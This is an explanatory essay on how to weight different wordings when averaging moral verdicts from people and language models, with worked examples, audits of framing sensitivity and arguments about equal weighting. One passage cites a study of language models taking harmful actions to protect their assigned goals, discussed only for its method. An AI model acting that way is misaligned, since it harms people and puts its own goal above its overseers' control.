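# Choosing the distribution of framings when averaging moral verdicts over wordings

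## What is being averaged, and why does it need weights?

Moral judgments often depend on how the case is worded. People who approve of a policy under one description may reject it under another, and large language models do the same. Psychologists call this a framing effect. A common remedy is to word the case in many ways and average the verdicts. The average needs weights that set how much each wording counts, and the result can depend on those weights when different wordings produce different verdicts.

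The best-known framing effect comes from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked students in the United States and Canada to imagine a disease outbreak likely to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

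Saving 200 people out of 600 leaves 400 dead, so both groups faced the same choice, and Tversky and Kahneman called the two problems "effectively identical". They explained the reversal by saying that people tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and take risks when choosing between losses, and that the wording affects whether they think of lives gained or lives lost. Each student read only one version, so the figures do not show which individuals would have changed their minds. But if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have taken the sure option in the first wording and the gamble in the second.

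The effect has been replicated, but at a smaller size. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the experiment in 2014 as part of a project with 36 samples and 6,344 participants. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, puts their estimate at between 53% and 67% of the original effect. Gaines tested a COVID-19 version on 1,000 Americans in the autumn of 2020 and found a gap of only about 5 percentage points, too small to distinguish from chance. Most other replications during the pandemic, however, found effects at least as large as the 2014 one.

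Gaines also tried a third wording, which gave both the deaths and the lives saved. The sure option was slightly more popular under this wording than under either of the other two. A wording that mentions both sides therefore has its own effect on the answers, and it cannot be used in place of the average of the others.

### How common are framing effects in moral judgment?

The broadest evidence concerns descriptions that stress good or bad outcomes, as in the disease problem. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled 146 experiments of this kind with 49,564 participants. In experiments where each participant saw only one version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57). This figure is probably too high, because small studies with weak results seem to be missing from the published record. When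 McDonald and colleagues added estimates for 93 missing results, the effect fell to 0.22.

An effect of 0.50 is roughly the difference between 61% and 39% of people endorsing an option, and 0.22 is roughly the difference between 55% and 45%. The original 72% and 22% correspond to an effect of about 1.2, which is much larger than is typical. Over its many repetitions, the disease problem averaged only 0.55, against 0.46 for all other scenarios.

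The effects also varied widely around the average. About 80% of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than sampling error. McDonald and colleagues put the variance of the true effects at 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, some are close to zero or slightly reversed, and others exceed 1.0. So the pooled figure is a weak predictor of how far wording will move the verdict on any particular case.

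Some changes of wording hardly matter. In *Wording effects in moral judgments*, O'Hara, Sinnott-Armstrong and Sinnott-Armstrong (2010) gave 740 people 15 short cases, including lying, incest and several trolley problems, in which saving a group from a runaway train means that one person dies. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far they agreed that the act was "wrong", "inappropriate", "forbidden" or "blameworthy", with or without "morally" in front. Average ratings ranged from 5.81 for "wrong" to 5.45 for "blameworthy". The choice of adjective made a clear difference for disgusting acts and victimless offences, but even there it did not move the average across the midpoint of the scale. When every wording gives an average on the same side of the midpoint, no choice of weights can change the verdict.

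The order of the cases had a larger effect. Participants who saw the mildest trolley problem first, where flipping a switch sends the train onto a side track, gave the three problems an average disapproval of 3.73, while those who saw it last gave 4.90. For one problem, the shift did cross the midpoint. Among people asked whether the act was "morally wrong", the average was 3.50 when the problem came after the side-track case and 5.34 when it came after a case in which someone pushes a man off a footbridge. Only a few dozen people saw each combination, so the figures are rough.

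### The assumption behind averaging

Averaging usually rests on the assumption that wording has no bearing on the right answer. McDonald and colleagues make this assumption when they argue that framing changes which moral judgments people accept without changing which ones are correct. If so, anyone who gives opposite answers to two equivalent versions is wrong about at least one, even if nobody can tell which. The influence of wording then looks like measurement noise, and the standard way to reduce noise is to average repeated measurements. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* uses similar reasoning to explain why people's overall pattern of answers to a series of dilemmas stays fairly stable over short periods. Distortions in single answers plausibly average out across the series.

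Even if wording is irrelevant to the right answer, an average over wordings can miss it. Random errors cancel because they fall equally on both sides of the truth, but errors caused by wording may not. Suppose that 62% of people would choose the sure option in the disease problem if wording had no influence on them. The "saved" version, at 72%, is then 10 points too high, and the "die" version, at 22%, is 40 points too low. Their average is 47%, which wrongly suggests that only a minority would choose the sure option.

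Some critics deny that wording is irrelevant, arguing that supposedly equivalent versions convey different information. The psychologist David Mandel has argued that the effect in the disease problem depends on a linguistic artifact, since readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. In *Exactly*, a post on the blog Data Colada, Joe and Leif (2013) reran the problem with more precise wording and found that the effect survived. Their result answers only that objection to that problem, so other supposedly equivalent pairs need to be checked separately. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) argues that if a reader can legitimately interpret two paraphrases differently, a language model's different answers to them are not evidence of failure. "Wrong" and "blameworthy" may be such a pair. O'Hara and colleagues found only small differences but still advise researchers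 not to treat the two terms as interchangeable.

People's judgments may also be orderly within each framing. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, a 2022 study, proposes that the mind builds a temporary ranking of the options for each frame. This predicts that people who change their judgments between frames will still be consistent within each one. In the test, 1,745 people judged 21 versions of a wartime dilemma under two frames. The frames differed in how willing the people involved were, which many would consider morally relevant, so the experiment does not show that mere wording has the same effect. If it does, averaging over wordings would blend two coherent views into one that perhaps nobody holds.

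### The averaged verdict

A few definitions make the problem exact. A *framing* is one particular wording or order in which someone presents a moral case and its question, with the facts of the case unchanged. The *wording set* is the finite list of framings that go into the average. For each framing f, the *frame-specific verdict* p_f is the share of people who endorse a given option under that framing or, for a language model, the probability that the model endorses it. A *weighting* gives each framing a non-negative number w_f, and these numbers sum to 1. The *averaged verdict* is then

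V(w) = Σ_f w_f p_f

V(w) is the sum of each framing's verdict multiplied by its weight. The option counts as endorsed if V(w) exceeds a *decision threshold*, often one half. V(w) can also be read as the chance that a randomly chosen person endorses the option when the framing is drawn at random with probabilities w_f.

In the disease problem, p_f for the sure option is 0.72 under the "saved" framing and 0.22 under the "die" framing. *Equal weighting*, which gives every framing in the set the same weight, yields 0.47, so the gamble has a narrow majority. A modest shift of weight toward the "saved" framing would reverse this.

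Every way of combining the answers gives each wording a weight. Pooling all 307 students weights each wording by the number of students who read it, and the two groups happened to be almost equal in size. If twice as many students had read the "saved" version as the other version, the pooled share choosing the sure option would have been about 55%, even though nobody's opinion had changed. Asking the question in only one wording gives that wording all the weight.

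### The same average for language models

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave this average a formal definition for language models, under the name *marginal action likelihood*. For a scenario x and an action a, it is

p(a | Z(x)) = Σ_z p(a | z(x)) p(z)

Here Z is a set of question forms, z(x) is the scenario x put in form z, and p(z) is the probability of that form. The term p(a | z(x)) is the frame-specific verdict p_f, and p(z) is the weight w_f.

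They used six question forms, made from three templates with the two actions in either order. One template presents the actions as options A and B, another has the model repeat the action it chooses, and the third has it compare the two. They sampled several answers to each form, sorted them by the action they expressed, and averaged the resulting shares across the six forms.

Scherrer and colleagues left the choice of p(z), the distribution over question forms, to the analyst, because a natural distribution would require a model of how typical users ask, which they considered hard to build. They warned that "different choices of p(z) can lead to different inferences", and gave every form the same probability in their own analysis.

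Scherrer and colleagues also saw that the average discards information. A model that always picks an action under three of the six forms and never under the other three has a marginal action likelihood of 0.5, and so does a model that picks it half the time under each form. To tell such models apart, they added a consistency score, which measures how far the answers under each form depart from the average over forms. That average also weights the forms equally.

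In the 2023 study, most of the 28 models chose the commonsense action in clear cases and were uncertain in ambiguous ones, and for some models the uncertainty came from the wording. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* and found that newer models are more decided on the ambiguous cases.

Newer models are still sensitive to wording. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) gave 20 moral dilemmas to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning. In every configuration, the form of the question or of the answer options had some effect on the answers. More reasoning changed these effects but did not remove them. Huang observes that most studies of robustness to wording either report the variation as a consistency score or average over it.

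Researchers who average still tend to use equal weights. Sauter and Schirmer adopted the marginal action likelihood and its six question forms and set p(z) to 1/|Z|, the same value for each form. They count a judgment as flipped when the result crosses 0.5. They also describe the measure as invariant to the question form, but this is true only in that the result no longer depends on which of the six forms a researcher asks. It still depends on p(z) and on which forms are in the set.

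In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) call averaging common practice in the moral evaluation of language models and show that it can hide differences between the results being averaged. They had five models choose the worse of two moral violations, using six sets of cases and two orders of presentation, and then took the plain average of the 12 probabilities for each pair of moral principles. For four of the models, the averages produced a tidy and nearly identical ranking of the principles, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Part of this mismatch may reflect content, since the six sets contained different cases. But order had a large effect of its own, since reversing it changed the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies in 26 of 30 comparisons.

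Equal weights can also become unequal without anyone deciding to change them. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) defines a model's preference as an average over a distribution of prompt variants, but doesn't specify the distribution in that definition. For their short multiple-choice questions, Jaipersaud and Creager use ten equally weighted variants, made up of five phrasings in two option orders. In their open-ended experiments, a model can also give an answer that commits to neither option, so they pool the committed answers from all variants and calculate the share that are harmful. As they note, a variant that draws more committed answers counts for more in that share, even though every variant had the same number of runs.

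## How far can the choice of weights move the verdict?

Changing the weights can move the overall verdict further when the frame-specific verdicts are further apart. V(w) is a weighted average, so it cannot fall below the lowest p_f or rise above the highest. It can take every value in between, because gradually shifting all the weight from the framing with the lowest verdict to the framing with the highest moves V(w) continuously from one to the other.

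The choice of weights can change the verdict exactly when some p_f lie above the decision threshold and others lie below it. If the threshold is 50% and an option gets 45%, 70% and 90% under three framings, an analyst could reject it by giving the first framing enough weight.

In the disease problem, V = 0.22 + 0.50w, where w is the weight on the lives-saved wording. Equal weights give 0.47, and the verdict reverses once w exceeds 0.56. At that point the other wording has a weight of 0.44, so the heavier weight is only about 1.27 times the lighter one.

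### How unequal must the weights be?

That figure of 1.27 is the *reversal ratio*, the smallest ratio between the heaviest and lightest weight that reverses the equal-weight verdict. It is more informative than knowing only that a reversal is possible, since the reversal may require putting nearly all the weight on one framing. Limiting the ratio also narrows the range of V. If neither wording of the disease problem can have more than twice the weight of the other, w lies between one third and two thirds, and V runs from about 0.39 to 0.55, so the verdict can still go either way.

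With more framings, the calculation resembles one that statisticians make when they are unsure how much to weight each person in a sample. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (2017) proves that, if each weight can vary only within fixed limits, the average is highest when every value above some cutoff gets the largest weight allowed and every value below it gets the smallest.

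Placing the cut at the threshold shows whether the average can cross it. Let E be the total amount by which p_f exceeds the threshold across the framings above it, and let S be the total amount by which p_f falls short across the framings below it. If each framing above the threshold gets R times the weight of each framing below, the average exceeds the threshold when R × E is greater than S. The reversal ratio is S/E if equal weighting rejects the option and E/S if it endorses it. In the disease problem, S is 0.28 and E is 0.22, so the ratio is again 1.27.

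### Two general results

The effect of unequal weights depends on whether they go together with the verdicts. Write p̄ for the equal-weight average over n framings. The shift away from it is

V(w) − p̄ = Σ_f (w_f − 1/n) p_f

The differences w_f − 1/n sum to zero, so subtracting p̄ from every p_f leaves the total unchanged:

V(w) − p̄ = Σ_f (w_f − 1/n)(p_f − p̄) = n × Cov(w, p)

Cov(w, p), the covariance of weights and verdicts, is the sum divided by n, the number of framings. In the disease problem with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, each weight is 1/6 from the mean weight and each verdict is 0.25 from the mean verdict, so the covariance is 1/24. Multiplying by the two framings gives 0.083, which raises the average from 0.47 to 0.55.

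If weights and verdicts are uncorrelated, even very unequal weights give the same average as equal weights. So the accidental weights in Jaipersaud and Creager's open-ended experiments distort the pooled share of harmful answers only if that share was unusually high or low in the variants that drew more committed answers.

The other result limits the disagreement between any two weightings, w and v. Take the framings to which w gives more weight than v, and add up the extra weight. Both weightings sum to 1, so w must give exactly that much less to the remaining framings. This amount, d, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the weights, and mathematicians call it the *total variation distance*. To get from v to w, one has to move an amount d of weight between framings. Each unit moved changes the average by at most the gap between the highest and lowest verdict, so

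|V(w) − V(v)| ≤ d × (max p_f − min p_f)

The disease problem has a range of 0.50, and its equal-weight average is 0.03 below the threshold. Therefore, no weighting within a distance of 0.03/0.50 = 0.06 from equal weights can change the verdict. This limit is exact when there are only two framings, so the verdict reverses when the weight on the higher-scoring framing reaches 0.56.

If the weights are capped so that none is more than R times another, their distance from equal weights is at most (√R − 1)/(√R + 1). By the same inequality, the average can then differ from its equal-weight value by at most about 17% of the range when R is 2, a third when R is 4, and half when R is 9. People who disagree about weights but accept a modest cap will get similar averages unless the range is wide, though their verdicts may still differ if the average is close to the threshold.

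### Why rankings can be stable when verdicts are not

Researchers often want to rank many dilemmas by how strongly people or models endorse the action, and the weights may hardly affect the ranking. Suppose that under two framings the endorsement rates are 90% and 70% for dilemma A, 72% and 22% for dilemma B, and 40% and 10% for dilemma C. Both framings rank A above B and B above C, so every weighted average does too. But the average for B can fall anywhere from 22% to 72%, so the verdict on B still depends on the weights.

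The ranking of dilemmas can stay fairly stable when the weights change, even if the framings disagree on some pairs. Psychologists studied the same question for test scores, where the items correspond to framings and the test takers to dilemmas. According to Wainer's *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (1976), Wilks proved in 1938 that if there are enough items and they all correlate positively, virtually any weighted combination gives the same prediction. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) applies this to selection from the top of a list, where the weights make little difference because the rank order stays almost constant.

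For two items, McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, gives an exact formula. Suppose that two framings vary equally across dilemmas and that their verdicts have a correlation of ρ. An average with weights w and 1 − w then has the following correlation with the equal-weight average:

√((1 + ρ)/2) / √(1 − 2(1 − ρ)w(1 − w))

With weights of three to one, the weighted average of two framings has a correlation of 0.89 with their equal-weight average even when the framings are uncorrelated, and 0.99 when the correlation between the framings, ρ, is 0.8. But when ρ is −0.93, the equal-weight average accounts for only about 12% of the variance in the three-to-one average.

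McClelland thought such negative correlations were typical of real decisions. People can reject an option that is worse in every respect without help, and the remaining options involve trade-offs, such as a cheaper but slower way to travel to work. Similarly, the weights on framings can affect how two dilemmas are ranked only if the framings disagree about that ranking. Wasson and colleagues found many such disagreements in language models when they reversed the order of presentation.

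The choice of weights can change verdicts even when two wordings correlate perfectly across dilemmas, because a correlation ignores the overall level of endorsement. If endorsement of every dilemma is 20 percentage points higher under one wording than under the other, the two wordings correlate perfectly and every weighting gives the same ranking. But for dilemmas with between 30% and 50% endorsement under the less favourable wording, the verdict still depends on the weights.

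A framing's weight is also a poor guide to its influence on a ranking. If nearly every dilemma scores between 60% and 65% under one framing, that framing adds about the same amount to each average and hardly affects the order. *Ratings and rankings* (2011) describes this problem in composite indices, whose users tend to read the weights as measures of importance. Putting all the items on the same scale does not fully solve it, because an item that correlates more strongly with the others still contributes more to the variation in the total (*Purely analytic composites*, 2026).

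### Averaging probabilities, votes or log-odds

The rule for combining framings can also reverse a verdict, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose three equally weighted framings have p_f of 0.95, 0.40 and 0.40. Their mean is 0.58, so the option counts as endorsed. But if each framing instead counts as one vote, in favor when its p_f exceeds one half and against otherwise, the option loses by two to one. The results differ because only the mean reflects how large the majority was under the first framing.

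Analysts can also average the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and convert the result back to a probability. Log-odds are zero at a probability of 0.50 and stretch the scale near 0 and 1, so going from 0.95 to 0.99 counts as much as going from 0.50 to 0.84. The three framings have log-odds of 2.94, −0.41 and −0.41, which average 0.71, or a probability of 0.67.

Here averaging the log-odds gives the same verdict as the mean, but it can also give a verdict that differs from both the mean and the majority vote. If p_f is 0.02, 0.75 and 0.75 for three framings, the mean is 0.51 and two of the three framings favour the option, but the averaged log-odds correspond to a probability of 0.36.

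With two equally weighted framings and a threshold of one half, the mean and the log-odds average always give the same verdict. For the disease problem they are 0.47 and 0.46. With unequal weights they can differ slightly, since the log-odds average reverses the verdict only when the lives-saved wording has more than 0.57 of the weight. A vote between the two wordings is tied at equal weights, and any inequality in the weights would break the tie.

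The literature on combining forecasts calls the mean of probabilities *linear pooling* and the mean of log-odds *logarithmic pooling*. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that logarithmic pooling is appealing because an expert's very low probability for an outcome strongly affects the result. According to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), the right rule depends on how the reports arose, and an equal-weight average of log-odds is exact when, for example, two reports repeat the same evidence.

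Framings of one case present the same facts, but p_f is a share of answers, not an expert's probability estimate. Averaging log-odds makes most sense if each wording shifts the log-odds by a fixed amount and the shifts cancel across the set. The mean of p_f needs no such assumption if the aim is to describe how often people would endorse the option under a randomly drawn framing. Log-odds also become infinite when p_f is 0 or 1, so a single framing with unanimous answers decides the result, however small its weight, unless the analyst adjusts the figure. Unanimous answers are rare in large surveys of people but common in language models.

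### How wide is the spread in language models?

In *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 23 models on 14 dilemmas from medicine, finance, business, law, education, science and war. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, by the same researchers, covers 16 models and the same dilemmas. The two audits also share their framings and many of their models, so they are not independent evidence.

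In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with one of four proposals:

- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

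Each model answered 30 times under each framing. The researchers counted agreement with a "should" proposal, or disagreement with a "should not" proposal, as endorsement of the robbery. For each model and dilemma, they subtracted the lowest endorsement rate from the highest. This difference is the most that changing the weights can move V.

In the 23-model audit, the average width was 0.52. It was 0.81 for small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and 0.36 for both the American and the Chinese commercial models. The width was at least 0.5 for 45.2% of the combinations of model and dilemma. An interval that covers at least half of the scale must contain the midpoint, so in these combinations changing the weights of the four framings can reverse the verdict, leaving aside cases where a framing lies exactly at the midpoint.

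The width was below 0.2 in only 13.0% of combinations. In those, the choice of weights can change the verdict only if the equal-weight average is within 0.15 of the threshold. Moving from equal weights to all the weight on one of four framings shifts three quarters of the weight, so the average changes by at most three quarters of the width, which is less than 0.15.

These widths are somewhat too large, because chance alone separates the highest of four observed rates from the lowest. The 16-model audit used simulation to estimate this effect at between 0.02 and 0.05 for most models. That is small compared with the observed average widths, which ranged from 0.18 for GPT-5.1 to 0.86 for two of the small models. Reasoning before answering narrowed the width for at least one model, Grok 4.1, which averaged 0.47 without it and 0.20 with it. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

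The published endorsement rates also make it possible to calculate reversal ratios, with one half as the threshold:

| Data | Models | Lowest and highest p_f | Equal-weight average | Reversal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-model audit, all dilemmas | Small open-weight | 0.24 to 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.7 |
| | US commercial | 0.25 to 0.57 | 0.37 | about 8 |
| | Chinese | 0.21 to 0.44 | 0.35 | no reversal |
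| 23-model audit, all dilemmas | Small open-weight | 0.29 to 0.97 | 0.63 | 3.0 |
| | US commercial | 0.25 to 0.61 | 0.40 | 4.6 |
| | Chinese | 0.27 to 0.49 | 0.35 | no reversal |
| 16-model audit, robbery only | Small open-weight | 0.52 to 1.00 | 0.88 | no reversal |
| | US commercial | 0.00 to 0.98 | 0.46 | 1.4 |
| | Chinese | 0.20 to 0.50 | 0.34 | no reversal |

Even when rates vary widely across framings, the choice of weights cannot change the verdict if all the rates are on the same side of one half. In the robbery dilemma, the small open-weight models' rates differed by 48 percentage points, but all four were above one half. For the American models, the verdict reverses if "He should not rob the store" gets about 1.4 times the weight of each other framing. Their average over all 14 dilemmas appears much less sensitive to the weights, requiring a ratio of at least 4.6 to reverse the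 verdict, because it combines dilemmas in which wording had different effects.

Leaving out a framing gives it a weight of zero. That may be justified here, because the researchers warn that the two proposals about saving the daughter change more than whether the sentence is negative. If an analyst keeps only "should rob" and "should not rob", the American models' average rises from 0.46 to 0.69, and they appear to endorse the robbery.

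Part of this dependence comes from the answer format. Human coders read 198 responses from the 16-model audit and found that 39 of the 102 counted as endorsements did not really endorse the action. In most of these, the model's reasoning opposed it. The coders' estimates of genuine endorsement, averaged over models and dilemmas, were 34% for the plain "should" framing, 26% for the plain "should not" framing and 42% for the longer "should not" framing. These estimates span only 16 points and are all below 50%, so no weighting of the three would produce majority endorsement overall. The sample is too small to show whether the same holds for individual dilemmas.

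Other changes of wording have smaller effects. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, gave four models 2,939 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, since the models disagreed with themselves on 4% to 13% of unedited posts. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. The instructions had a larger effect. Three ways of giving them led to the same verdict for only 35.7% of the model-post pairs compared. The verdicts had five categories, so not every change would cross a yes-or-no threshold.

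If the trivial edits in a wording set all give similar verdicts, it hardly matters how an analyst divides weight among them. Their total weight relative to retellings or different instructions matters much more. The weights also matter more for morally ambiguous posts, where Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that changes of verdict were concentrated.

Ordinary paraphrases may have little effect even on average endorsement rates. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compared 262 prompts with paraphrases that had passed checks for equivalent meaning. None of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable shift in its choices. But the comparison pooled all the prompts, so opposite shifts on individual prompts could have cancelled out.

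## Is equal weighting of a set of paraphrases neutral?

Equal weighting gives every paraphrase on a list the same influence, but it can weight the kinds of wording very unequally. Each kind's share depends on which wordings someone chose to produce and keep. If the list contains eight trivial edits and two retellings from another point of view, the trivial edits get 80% of the weight.

### How researchers build a paraphrase set

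Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) argued in *State of What Art?* that testing a language model with a single instruction is unreliable, and proposed measuring its performance over many paraphrases. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write the paraphrases in three ways. It rephrased an existing instruction, described the task and then wrote new instructions in a single request, or did similar work over three requests. A member of the team then removed faulty paraphrases.

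The describe-then-write method supplied 57% of the surviving paraphrases for a set of simple language tasks, but only 29% for a set of harder tasks. Equal weighting therefore gives that method about twice as much influence on the average for the simple tasks as on the average for the harder ones. Removing failed paraphrases also changed the mix, because for the simple tasks the checker rejected 21% of the paraphrases from the three-request method but only 4% of those from the describe-then-write method.

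Researchers who write the wordings by hand set the weights by deciding how many to write. Scherrer and colleagues wrote three templates, so each got a third of the weight. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026), which compares models' moral judgments across languages, uses templates written separately for each language, so some of the difference between languages may come from the templates.

When a model writes the paraphrases, the mix of wording types may be accidental. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) generated rewordings of the instructions given to models that grade other models' answers, and only afterwards identified six ways in which the rewordings differed, such as syntax, length and choice of verb. It did not set in advance how many of each kind to include.

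Stricter instructions to the generator exclude some framings. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 choices between a living being and an object, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. It had to keep the two options in their original order, so the reverse order got no weight. The researchers then checked that each rewrite kept the meaning and constraints, read as natural English and changed the wording substantially. They dropped 23 rewrites.

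Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, describe a fuller procedure for factual and mathematical questions:

1. GPT-4.1-mini writes several paraphrases, with cues that encourage a new structure or a different style.
2. A filter discards any paraphrase that shares 80% or more of its words with the original, measured against the shorter of the two texts.
3. GPT-4.1-mini checks that the paraphrase asks for exactly the same information.
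4. A second model checks that the original and the paraphrase imply each other, and discards the pair if its score is below 0.75.

Human annotators agreed in 92% to 98% of cases that the surviving pairs had the same meaning. Faghih and colleagues then averaged accuracy over each set with equal weights and also took a majority vote.

The word filter removes the lightest edits and the meaning checks remove the heaviest, so the paraphrases in between get all the weight. The meaning checks could easily reject one wording of the disease problem as a paraphrase of the other, because "200 people will be saved" implies "400 people will die" only for a reader who knows that 600 are at risk and does the subtraction. The word filter also compares each paraphrase only with the original, so two nearly identical paraphrases can both pass.

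### Adding a copy

In the disease problem, equal weights on the "saved" and "die" wordings give 0.47, so the sure option loses. Suppose an analyst adds a third wording, "200 people will be rescued", and 72% of readers choose the sure option under it, the same share as under "saved". The average becomes (0.72 + 0.72 + 0.22)/3 = 0.55, and the sure option wins. Adding a near-copy of the "die" wording instead would lower the average to 0.39.

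An analyst can produce any set of fractional weights under equal weighting by repeating items, because a wording that appears m times on a list of M entries has a total weight of m/M. The reversal ratio measures how much repetition a reversal requires. In the disease problem the ratio is 1.27, so listing the "saved" wording twice is enough. For the American models in Elkins and Chun's 16-model audit, the ratio for the average over all dilemmas is about 8, so an analyst would have to list each framing above one half eight or nine times.

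The problem is general. Consider two requirements for a rule that sets the weights from the list alone:

- *Equal treatment*: exchanging the labels of two wordings leaves the weights unchanged.
- *Copy independence*: adding a wording with the same verdict as one already on the list leaves the averaged verdict unchanged.

No rule can meet both when the verdicts differ. Equal treatment means that any two wordings have the same weight, so each of n wordings has a weight of 1/n. Now add a copy of wording g. Equal treatment applies to the longer list too, so every weight becomes 1/(n + 1). If the old average was p̄, the new one is

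(n p̄ + p_g)/(n + 1) = p̄ + (p_g − p̄)/(n + 1)

Adding a copy of wording g to an equally weighted set leaves the average verdict, p̄, unchanged only if the verdict on that wording, p_g, equals p̄. When the verdicts differ, at least one is above or below the average, and copying its wording moves the average towards it.

Adding one duplicate to a set of 100 wordings has little effect on the average, because the shift is divided by n + 1. But a generator that favours one style can produce dozens of near-copies, and making the set larger then doesn't stop them from skewing the average.

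The proof does not cover rules that also use the verdicts. For example, the midpoint between the highest and lowest verdicts treats all wordings alike and is unaffected by copies. But it puts all the weight on the two wordings with the most extreme verdicts, so adding a single eccentric wording can move it a long way.

Voting theorists have studied a similar problem. In 1987, Tideman introduced *independence of clones*, the requirement that adding a near-identical candidate should not change an election's result. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that a standard method of training language models on human preferences fails a version of this requirement. The method in effect ranks answers by how often people prefer them to the other answers in the pool, so adding near-copies can change the scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern,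 Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of variants of an answer reflects sampling and filtering as much as human preference. It adds that exact copies are often easy to merge, but near-copies are harder to deal with.

In an average over framings, paraphrases that repeat the same framing are more like extra voters than extra candidates. But elections give voters equal weight because each is a separate person with a claim to be counted, and a second way of saying that 200 people will live has no such claim.

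### The principle of indifference

A natural argument for equal weights is that nothing favours one paraphrase over another. This applies the *principle of indifference*, which the economist John Maynard Keynes named in 1921. Under this principle, alternatives should have equal probability if we know of no reason to prefer one to another. The averaged verdict is the chance of endorsement under a randomly drawn framing, and we can use the principle to set the probabilities for that draw. These probabilities, which are the weights on the framings, are not degrees of belief, since nobody is wondering which wording is the true one.

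In *Ignorance and Indifference*, Norton (2008) presents the relabelling argument for equal weights, which he credits to the physicist Edwin Jaynes, and a counterexample from Keynes. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we have no idea which. Equal weighting gives France a probability of 1/3. But if we describe the options as France and the British Isles, it gives France 1/2. Similarly, the "die" wording gets a third of the weight if "saved" and "rescued" count as two alternatives, and half if they count as one.

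Some philosophers reply that only one way of dividing up the options is appropriate. Norton finds this far-fetched, and adds that the paradox returns if we are too ignorant to know which division that is. He concludes that no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. On his account, someone who knows nothing has the same degree of belief in "France", "Ireland" and "the British Isles", whereas the probability of the British Isles must be the sum of the probabilities of its parts. Norton may be right about ignorance, but his solution does not help an analyst who wants an average, since the weights in an average must add up to 1.

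### Choosing a chord at random

An analyst who averages over every possible wording, to avoid the arbitrariness of a list, still has to choose how to sample the wordings, and the result can depend on that choice. Sentences can be any length, so there are infinitely many wordings, and equal weights on an infinite list cannot sum to 1. Limiting the length makes the number finite, but most of the weight would then go to the longest wordings, because there are far more long sentences than short ones.

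The mathematician Joseph Bertrand gave the classic example of this in 1888. Draw a chord of a circle at random, that is, a straight line between two points on its edge. How likely is the chord to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle? Three methods give three answers:

- Fix one end of the chord and choose the other at random along the circumference. The chord is longer if the second end lies in the middle third of the circumference, measured from the first, so the probability is 1/3.
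- Choose a point at random along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles. The chord is longer if the point lies in the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Choose the midpoint of the chord at random within the circle. The chord is longer if the midpoint lies in an inner circle with half the radius and therefore a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method gives equal weight to equal parts, but the first divides the circumference, the second a length and the third an area. Similarly, an analyst could spread weight evenly over sentences, grammatical structures or ways of describing the outcome.

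Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed, but Shackel, in *Bertrand’s Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form. Louis Marinoff tries to solve the paradox by treating the question as several questions, one for each way of drawing the chord, each with its own answer. Shackel replies that Bertrand was asking about random choice in general, and that a principle meant to handle ignorance should also handle ignorance of the method. Bas van Fraassen had made the related point that nobody needs the principle once they know which quantity to treat as evenly distributed. Jaynes argued instead that the symmetries of the problem single out 1/2, but Shackel thinks this solves only a narrower problem about throwing straws at a circle.

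Shackel also considers averaging over the methods themselves, which he calls *meta-indifference*. Equal weights on the three methods above give a probability of 0.36. But Shackel rejects the midpoint method on other grounds, and without it the average is 0.42. There are infinitely many possible methods and no natural measure over them, so there are many conflicting ways to weight them evenly, and the paradox recurs. An analyst who cannot choose between several weightings of framings faces the same problem when averaging over those weightings.

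Some statisticians and philosophers prefer the *maximum entropy principle*, which is to choose the most uncertain distribution that fits what is known. Entropy, −Σ w_f ln w_f for a finite list, measures the uncertainty. For n wordings and no other information, it is highest when every weight is 1/n, so the principle leads to equal weights again. Adding "rescued" to the disease problem therefore changes the average just as before.

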